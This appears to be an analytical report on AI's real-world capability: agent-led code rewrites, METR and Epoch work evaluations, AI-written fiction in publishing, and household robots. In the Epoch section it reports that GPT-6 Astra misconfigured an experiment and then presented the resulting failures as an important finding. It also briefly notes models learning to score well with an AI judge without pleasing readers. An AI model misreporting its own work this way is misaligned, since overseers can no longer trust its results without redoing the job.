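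Bun lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so it ran in the developers' test versions but was missing from the released program. In another, the translated code contained a placeholder that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

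Since June, Anthropic has used the new version inside Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison, who writes about AI and programming, checked this by searching his installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust files.

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. This software manages sessions, calls AI models and gives them tools. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led the work. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. The new program has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub said the project took about $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed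 a year or two.

GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the program to other software. But no person read all of the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they enter a program). They average more than 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer can study closely.

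GitHub relied partly on automated tests and partly on a gradual switch. Toub's team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way, so any fault would show up soon after the change that caused it. Sumner had been able to replace everything at once because his tests covered so much.

### Why a rewrite suits AI

The old program defines what the new one should do. If engineers are unsure how the new version should handle some input, they can run the old one and compare. When the developers of Ladybird, a web browser, moved part of its JavaScript engine to Rust with AI help, they required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output. According to the developer's account quoted in Willison (2026), the job came to 25,000 lines and took about two weeks, with a person steering the agents through hundreds of small prompts.

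Speed also removes one of the main reasons that rewrites fail. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites usually go. A team expects to need nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the new one must then include them. The work takes 18 months or more, often after a freeze on new features. An 11-day rewrite is finished before the old program has changed much.

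The method works less well where tests are missing. Engineer's Codex points out that agents tend to miss the undocumented behavior of old systems, and governments and banks own many such systems. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize systems of several million lines within months. Sumner's port ran at nearly one and a half million lines a month, so the pace is possible. But Bun had a million checks and the engineer who designed it, and a bank's forty-year-old payment system may have neither.

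Ryan Greenblatt gives a more general explanation in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering. When a result is easy to check, an agent can write a set of tests and keep working on whatever fails. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because the next round of tests exposes it. On other work, agents make similar mistakes and often don't notice them. Greenblatt thinks an agent's ability to check its own work as it goes matters more than the advantage that easy-to-check tasks have in training.

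In March 2026 he estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks that needed few new ideas was between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's suite, and he had expected it to be four times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thought the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. If so, a single model's horizon could vary by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of software work.

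Part of his evidence comes from his own experiments. He gave agents two projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, along with an hour or two's worth of written guidance. In each, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly beat a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and lacked features. The other seemed likely to end up worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor in both, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue when they treated the work as finished. Nobody else can repeat the tests because he has not named the projects.

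Bun fits this account. Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, which is 150 times the 40-hour week that METR's latest measurements suggest for the best models. METR's figure can still be right, because METR tests what an agent can do alone, whereas Sumner divided the job into thousands of small pieces, ran many agents at once and stepped in whenever the process failed.

Agents have also written large programs with no predecessor to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes one that reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing the Codex agent. The line count shows that agents can produce code on this scale, but not that the program is good, and there was no earlier version to compare it with. Somebody also has to decide what a new product should do and how it should feel to use, and teams often work that out by building something and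 changing their minds.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Even when a program has tests, they cover only part of what its maintainers want from a change. The code should also be easy to read, fit the rest of the project and not make later changes harder.

METR measured how much this matters using SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and tests its repairs. METR showed AI repairs to maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. In March 2026 it reported that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that had passed the tests, even after adjusting for how often they reject human repairs. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would. The finding is therefore a poor guide to how often maintainers would reject a current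 agent's work, but much better evidence that scores on this benchmark overstated how much usable work a model could do.

Reviewers at Microsoft have made similar decisions about changes they meant to use. Microsoft reported that over ten months GitHub's coding agent proposed 878 changes to dotnet/runtime, the core of the .NET programming platform, and that the team accepted 535 of them (61%). daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* gives the success rate as 67.9%, presumably because it leaves out proposals that were still open. The agent did best at removing and tidying code, with a success rate of 84.7%, and worst at making code faster, with 54.5%.

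Better setup instructions raised the team's success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so some of the early failures came from missing information that a new employee would also have needed. The team also found that its speed was now limited by reviewing code rather than writing it, which means that an agent producing twice as many changes would help little if the team had no time to read them.

The best-known evidence that AI might not save time comes from a trial METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

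That 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so people who cite it as a fact about current AI are relying on models that are several generations old. In February 2026 METR reported on a larger follow-up. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. But METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI was likely to help most with those tasks. It decided to redesign the experiment.

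The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured has held up better. Sumner's and Toub's estimates of how long their rewrites would have taken without AI are also personal judgments, and nobody ran a comparison. But the developers in the trial misjudged their time by a factor of about one and a half, and an error of that size would hardly affect Sumner's and Toub's conclusion. Even if Sumner's rewrite would have taken one engineer-year without AI instead of three, it would still have been far quicker with AI.

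### Epoch's employee standard

Most jobs include more than writing code. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work and graded them by the standards it sets for employees. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a small earlier test, in which researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks from his own and his colleagues' work, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do them, and found that the agents failed all three.

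In October 2026, Epoch ran a larger version with six models and 11 tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs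 returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

Astra's mistake is worse than a program that crashes, because a manager who received its report would have to examine the experiment's settings to discover that the main finding was false. That check takes much of the skill needed to do the job itself. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the same pattern in a separate test of 91 tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that only someone comparing several sources would catch. The leading model, the older Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

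In November Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including these two, met the employee standard. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model can therefore set a record on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would send back.

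The standard is demanding, and it leaves out much of AI's value. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save a person hours even if someone has to finish it. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The average score therefore understates how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over. The test's 11 tasks, all from one research organization, are also too few to represent office work in general.

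The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to a wider range of jobs, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors. AI can therefore do a growing share of work to a professional standard, though it still fails many complete assignments.

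### Is a large project just many small ones?

Steve Newman, one of the creators of Google Docs, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that agents that can do a week's work can't necessarily do a year's work by completing one weekly task after another. An engineer who finishes one part of a large program also learns something about the rest, such as a quirk of the data or a better way to test it. Enough of these lessons may persuade the engineer to rethink the whole design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, the lessons don't accumulate.

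Newman compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built the first version of Google Docs, then called Writely, in about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and solved problems as they arose. Scalyr, which he founded later, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years building a system to search enormous volumes of computer logs. Fixing faults one at a time would have been hopeless, so engineers had to recognize patterns and find single changes that removed a whole class of faults. When Scalyr lost its largest customer, it also had to choose a new strategy and redesign its system to match over several years. Newman says he could not have done this work when he built Writely, and he expects AI that has mastered one-year projects to find larger ones difficult for the same reasons.

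Cotra suggests the opposite in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job is a little easier to divide. But a month's work splits fairly well, and teams nearly always divide projects that would take one person years. Most large software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some acting as managers who divide up the work and keep records.

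Cotra doubts this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from a sense of the whole that written records don't fully capture, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who lack that sense might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they could keep far more detailed records than any human team would.

The disagreement greatly affects how to read METR's chart. Newman thinks software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years, or about 200,000 hours. That is about 12 doublings from a horizon of 40 hours. Under the strongest version of Cotra's suggestion, the threshold is 80 hours, one doubling away, although agents would have to succeed at that length consistently rather than just half the time.

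The rewrites offer some support to both. Separate agents translated Bun's 1,448 files, and a written guide gave them enough shared knowledge to produce a working program, as Cotra's argument would predict. But Bun's design already existed, and when agents kept making the same kind of mistake, it was Sumner who noticed and changed the process to prevent it. This is the skill Newman learned at Scalyr. Greenblatt's agents also tended to lose sight of the larger picture, in ways he thought someone who knew little about the project could spot.

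A better test would distinguish between the time a project takes one person and the time it takes a large team, as one of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed. Suppose one project takes one engineer two weeks, and another would take that engineer 1,600 hours but a team of twenty could finish it in two weeks. If large projects are collections of smaller tasks, groups of agents should do about as well on the second project as on the first. If Newman is right, they should do much worse on the second, and the gap should widen as projects grow. METR's older tasks could not reveal such a gap, because nearly all were too short for a team to save much time.

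Researchers could also give agents the same large project twice, once with a plan in which experienced engineers had divided the work into parts and once with only the goal. If the agents succeeded only with the plan, that would mean they can do the parts but can't yet divide the work. If they failed even with a good plan, they would more likely lack the knowledge that passes between parts.

The best evidence would come from leaving agents in charge of a new product for a year or more while customers kept asking for changes. Engineers could record whether each change took longer than the last, whether the same kinds of fault recurred, and how often a person had to rethink the design. If changes took no longer over time and people rarely intervened, Newman's objection would be much weaker. A program that became steadily harder to change would support his objection, even if it passed every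 test when it was finished.

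## Fiction good enough to publish

AI gets little clear feedback in fields like fiction, where no program can check whether a novel is good. Even so, fiction good enough to publish is a popular milestone, and people often predict that AI will soon reach it or say that it already has.

"Publishable" can refer to at least five tests: readers who don't know who wrote a text prefer it to one written by a person, an editor pays for it, the public buys it, critics praise it, or a jury gives it a prize. Books often pass one test and fail another, such as prizewinners that sell badly or bestsellers that are never reviewed. Whether a book is "Pulitzer-caliber", the standard in Marcus and Brundage's bet, depends on critics and juries, while a writer of Kindle romances mostly needs sales.

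Anyone judging AI fiction must define "publishable", because nearly any text can be self-published. Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing lets people put a book on sale at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 3.5 million self-published titles registered in the United States in 2025, about 84% of all titles registered that year.

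### A blind test of short excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025, last revised November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what readers prefer. It reports an experiment that the researchers preregistered, committing to their plan before collecting the data.

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing, including the Iowa Writers' Workshop, and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 award-winning authors. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

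The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the work of 30 living authors, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages they would use in the test.

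The 28 writers judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which and never judging their own work. So did 516 college-educated general readers. One task was to choose the better-written excerpt. The other was to choose the one closer to the author's style, with the author's original alongside. In the results below, an odds ratio above 1 favors AI and one below 1 favors the human writer:

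| AI method | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Instructions only | General readers | 1.06 (no clear preference) | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make a preference look more lopsided than it is. A companion paper with a similar design, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), gives percentages. The expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only instructions, and preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. In interviews afterwards, the writers said the result had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

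Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés that both AI detectors and trained readers pick up on. Leading detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions, which contained more of these clichés, compared with 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. At the study's rates, one of the human writers would have earned about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only the raw text, and someone would still have to steer the model, join the pieces and edit them into a book.

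The experiment is good evidence that AI can write a page in a given style that readers like at least as well as a skilled imitator's. It is weaker evidence about authorship, because the instructions supplied the content, so neither side had to invent a story, and the human writers were imitating someone else instead of using their own voices. The fine-tuned results also come from only 30 AI excerpts, each paired with three human ones. The results for models with only instructions are out of date, since all three models are now several generations old, though even then general readers thought their prose was better than the human writers'. In a later blind quiz in The New York Times, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

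The larger limit is that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested excerpts, not whole books. A 450-word excerpt is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel, too little for a reader to notice that a character has changed for no reason or that the ending doesn't follow from the beginning.

### Whole books

*AutoFiction* (2026) tests AI-generated novels with human readers. Its open-source platform generates and publishes the novels, and has 41 in various genres. Readers can review a book or comment on a chapter or paragraph, and the platform records how long they spend reading. Early readers found interesting descriptions and concepts, but also repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue. The novels often failed to stay coherent over their full length, and Newman expects a similar difficulty with large software projects.

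Good tests of whole novels by the latest models are scarce, mainly because reading takes so long. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people assess ten generated books, one from each of ten models, but they read only five randomly chosen passages per book. Agreement between the assessors was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) had two recent models write stories of up to 100,000 words, but used half as many prompts at that length because judging the results was expensive. Several other methods it tested could not reliably write more than about 10,000 words.

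Some of the weakness may come from how companies train their models rather than a general lack of ability. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) point out that fiction often needs deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, all of which companies train assistants to avoid. They trained a model to expand a prompt into increasingly detailed plans and then into the text of a real human book. The model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in their evaluation of writing quality.

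*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found something similar when models continued stories from public-domain books. An AI judge scored the results on a scale where the human original was a 10. The best general-purpose model, from Anthropic, scored 6.8, while special training raised a much smaller model from 2.8 to 8.2. The researchers then compared stories the small model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which, and preferred the trained version 19 times out of 20. That confirms the improvement, but they did not compare the stories with human writing, and a model can learn to score well with an AI judge without pleasing readers. Still, if special training helps this much, the fiction a chatbot writes on request is a poor guide to what AI can do.

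### The same story many times

Even if each AI novel were good, many of them together might be monotonous. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StoryScope*, using short stories. They had an AI model infer a writing prompt for each of 10,272 published stories, then gave every prompt to five models. Together, the published and AI stories numbered 61,608 and averaged about 5,000 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator comments on its theme. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with them.

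| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

The five models also resembled one another more than any of them resembled the human writers. Among the six stories for each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. A program that used only such narrative features, not style, could separate human from AI stories, scoring about 93% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Rewriting one model's stories to remove clichés and purple prose barely affected the program's performance, because the plots stayed the same.

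The comparison favors the human writers in one way. They were published authors who had chosen their own subjects, while all five models worked from the same summary of somebody else's story. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines how much of the resemblance comes from the prompts, and warns that automatic measures of variety can miss differences that human readers would notice. A writer who gives a model an unusual plot may get a more unusual story.

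Similar plots also bother some readers more than others. A literary jury that receives fifty tidy stories with the moral spelled out will probably tire of them. But many readers of romance and crime fiction come back for familiar patterns, and someone who reads only one AI novel won't notice that others resemble it.

### AI text at publishers and prizes

In 2026, books that apparently contained AI text passed several of the harder tests, until people found out.

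Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette, one of the largest publishers, picked it up. Hachette canceled the book in March 2026 after an analysis flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues describe it as the first commercially published novel to be canceled over such allegations. Ballard denied using AI and said that an editor of the self-published edition may have done so, according to Holistic News' *What We Lose When a Machine Writes the Novel*.

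The best-documented case is *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), a novel about migration by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. It sold very well, publishers planned translations in more than 20 countries, and it was one of 16 novels on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize. In September 2026 an anonymous account on X accused Orélien of having written nearly all of it with AI. The Académie Goncourt soon removed it from the list, saying it was in all likelihood very largely the work of an AI (Yaktu, *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection*, 2026). The detection company Pangram had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that its statistical method leaves some uncertainty. The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, told the broadcaster RTL that all the detectors gave the same result (*Tout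 convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026). There were also revelations of plagiarism.

Orélien denied using AI. He said he had begun the book in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, years before ChatGPT. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, at first stood by him, then collected his drafts and hired an outside analyst, who found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some files. On October 21 Boréal announced that he had used AI and ended its relationship with him, according to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026). Boréal did not know how much he had used it, and said "we will likely never have a definitive answer". The German publisher Rowohlt canceled its edition, as Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports.

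The evidence supports the claim that a book with an unknown amount of AI text got onto the Goncourt list, but not that AI can write a Goncourt contender. If Orélien's account of his 2019 draft is true, AI may have only revised a novel he had already written. If the academy is right, AI wrote most of the book. These would be very different achievements, and the metadata doesn't distinguish between them.

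One can't count such books, because these cases came to light when somebody ran a detector, and detectors missed 97% of the fine-tuned excerpts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. Other books may have passed unnoticed. False accusations are also possible. In November 2026, after The Bookseller (*Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*) reported that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent had dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, she denied having used AI to write the novel and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. Publishers are also adding AI to the process themselves. In a Wired feature summarized by The A.V. Club's *Read This*, bestselling authors complained that large publishers were forcing AI tools on them, with results that included invented quotations.

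### When readers know

Both publishers and the Goncourt objected to how the books were produced, and none of them said that the writing had got worse. Ordinary readers also react negatively, though much less strongly. Raj, Berg and Seamans' *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* compared people's ratings of creative writing with and without disclosure that AI was involved. Across 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, people rated identical text 6.2% lower on average when they believed that AI had written or helped to write it, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

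Participants found the work less authentic and enjoyed it less. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the effect. They ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

A penalty of 6.2% is modest, so a reader who clearly preferred an AI story without knowing its origin might still prefer it when it is labeled, particularly if it cost less, although Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test this. In much of the market the penalty never applies, because nobody tells readers that AI was used. The romance novelist Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software.

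### What cheap novels do to the market

Hart's output suggests how AI could change publishing without writing especially good books. She had earlier reported releasing more than 200 novels in a year and selling about 50,000 copies, an average of at most about 250 per book. No conventional publisher would want a single title to sell so few copies, but the total is respectable if each book costs little to make. Speed also helps sell them. Hart told The Guardian that Amazon's algorithm favors authors who release a new book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

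To see whether this happens on a large scale, Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through Pangram's AI detector and matched each book to its daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. In 20% of them, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text.

Those books did worse than the rest, earning 11.3% of the revenue and making up 10% of the top-selling 5% of titles. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000, and eight books under one author's name together brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's share. The detector examines only the text, so a person may have planned and edited these books heavily.

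The researchers argue that the flood also hurt authors who don't use AI. Revenue per book, counted from advance orders to 90 days after release, fell in six of eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven. This comparison is fairer than one based on quarterly totals, in which the number of books selling grew 19-fold and revenue only about 9-fold. The sample includes only books released since January 2023, so the number on sale was bound to grow from almost nothing, and older books usually sell less than new ones.

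The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived latest and was least common, and where books without AI text earned 35% more. We would expect this if AI books were taking sales from the others, and it makes a general slump a less likely explanation. It isn't proof, because there are only eight genres and they differ in many other ways, including changes in fashion. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, which a steady influx of AI books doesn't explain by itself.

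The study also shows that selling well and earning literary awards can be very different tests of whether fiction is "publishable". The researchers measured how much of a book consists of unusual phrases that already appear in a handful of older books. The average was 41.6% for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2% for self-published bestsellers without any, and 19.1% for novels that had won or been finalists for major literary awards. By this measure, the AI bestsellers are much closer to the books they compete with than to the award winners and finalists.

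Traditionally published novelists are worried as well. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a survey of 258 published novelists in early 2025, nine in ten of whom had conventional publishers. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to reduce their income. These answers are fears rather than measurements of AI's effects, and they come from a group with strong feelings about the subject, 97% of whom were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

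More concretely, 39% said AI had already cost them income. Part of that loss came from work other than novels. Most authors can't live on their books alone, and many also work as copywriters or translators, where clients have begun to use AI instead. AI can therefore make it harder to be a novelist even if it can't write good fiction.

### A deep change in a small trade

AI fiction does well on the first section's questions about cost and use, and poorly on the one about reliability. A model can produce a novel-length text for less than the price of a restaurant dinner for two, and thousands of people already sell or read the results. Some of this fiction is never sold, so sales figures understate its use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the conversations in a public collection of ChatGPT chats involved making up fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and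 erotica. But most AI books sell few copies, and someone still has to spend several hours reading a new one to find out whether it is any good.

For self-published genre fiction, the change may already be deep enough to count as narrowly transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. It would also be hard to undo. Amazon could limit uploads or require labels, but it would struggle to catch authors who lied, because fine-tuned text mostly gets past detectors. Literary fiction is better protected for now, because editors, critics and juries care who wrote a book and are willing to drop one because AI wrote it.

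Publishable AI fiction is bound to have only a small effect on the wider economy. All of British publishing, not just fiction, contributes about £11 billion a year, less than half a percent of the country's output. Better novels also do little to speed up science or AI research. The effects could be larger in other trades where entry is cheap and buyers can't easily tell who made what. Chakrabarty and colleagues name music, stock images and short-form writing as examples. The copywriting and translation that used to support novelists may matter more than the novels, since clients who need a product description rarely mind whether a person wrote it.

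## Robots that do housework

AI could produce a novel-length text before robots could fold a basket of laundry in an unfamiliar house, even though anyone can judge a folded shirt at a glance, while judging a novel takes hours. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. Similarly, computers mastered chess long before robots could reliably pick up the pieces.

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, attributes Moravec's paradox largely to a shortage of data. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) says that nobody writes detailed instructions for wiping a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and few people could put it into words. A model trained on text from the internet therefore learns little about the movements involved.

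### How household robots learn

Most developers start with a model pretrained on text, images and sometimes video. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson gives the example of making tea. Pretraining already covers what a teapot is and why someone might fill it, so developers mainly have to train the model on the movements.

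The robot's AI model learns actions from demonstrations. A person controls the robot remotely, often with a virtual-reality headset or by moving a second copy of the robot, and repeats a 10- to 30-second action hundreds of times. Developers then train the model to produce similar movements from what the robot's cameras see.

This method suits some chores better than others. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson explained in September 2025 that operators couldn't feel what the robot touched, could do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and seemed to place objects only to within 1 to 3 centimeters. Folding towels and T-shirts doesn't require finer control or a sense of touch. He therefore warned that a robot able to fold laundry may be much further from doing other chores than it looks.

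Some of these limits mattered less than Holson expected. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, but cameras near their fingers show the rubber bending or the bread squashing under a knife. Holson had thought spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but it needed only more demonstrations.

Sunday, a startup that makes a wheeled robot named Memo, collects most of its data without a robot. According to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), the company has sent gloves that record hand movements to more than 2,000 paid workers in some 500 homes. The gloves cost about $200 each.

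General-purpose chatbots can't yet replace this training. Anthropic found that language models handle objects far better when they work through a trained robot model than when they control a robot arm directly. Even then, the pair usually does worse than the robot model alone, though the best language models help with tasks the robot model can't do without them.

### Epoch's verdicts in February 2026

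Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots for Epoch AI on concrete tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they took whichever robot did it best and examined its reliability, its speed compared with a person, its cost, and its transfer to new places and objects. They then assigned the task to one of five stages:

| Stage | What robots have shown | Household chores at this stage |
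|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task, with core abilities unproven even in controlled settings | Cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, watering plants |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
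| Pilot deployment | Real use, in few places or for limited purposes | None |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | None |

Warehouse robots had already reached the last stage. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles objects from books to bags of candy at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. But Amazon can keep people out of the robot's area, store everything in standard compartments and call a worker when the arm can't handle an item. A home changes constantly, and nobody wants to retrain a robot whenever they buy something new. Rivière and Denain therefore consider transfer to new settings the main bottleneck. They advise readers to assume that a robot can't cope with new surroundings unless somebody has tested it there.

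Laundry and tidying ranked highest because robots had passed some tests of this kind on those chores. A Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, but towels vary much less than a family's clothes. A model trained on data from about 104 homes put away objects and made beds in homes it had not seen, though it often failed on the first try.

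Robots fell further short on the other chores. Figure's robot could load and start a dishwasher but did not load small cutlery, and no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen. Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into an outdoor can but had not tied the bag or taken it out of an indoor can. One humanoid watered plants but poured some of the water onto the leaves and the floor. Robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but none had made pasta or a salad.

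The verdicts also depend on how strictly Epoch defined each chore. A laundry robot could qualify even if it was ten times slower than a person and folded imperfectly. A cooking robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Cooking might have ranked higher if Epoch had defined it as leniently as laundry.

### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

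Holson created his challenge after watching humanoid robots compete at sports, which he thought mattered less to people than chores. He set 15 tasks in five events, with a bronze, silver and gold medal in each, and demonstrated them himself. The tasks included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing grease off a pan. To win, a company had to submit an uncut video at normal speed of a general-purpose robot doing the task by itself, taking no more than ten times as long as Holson had.

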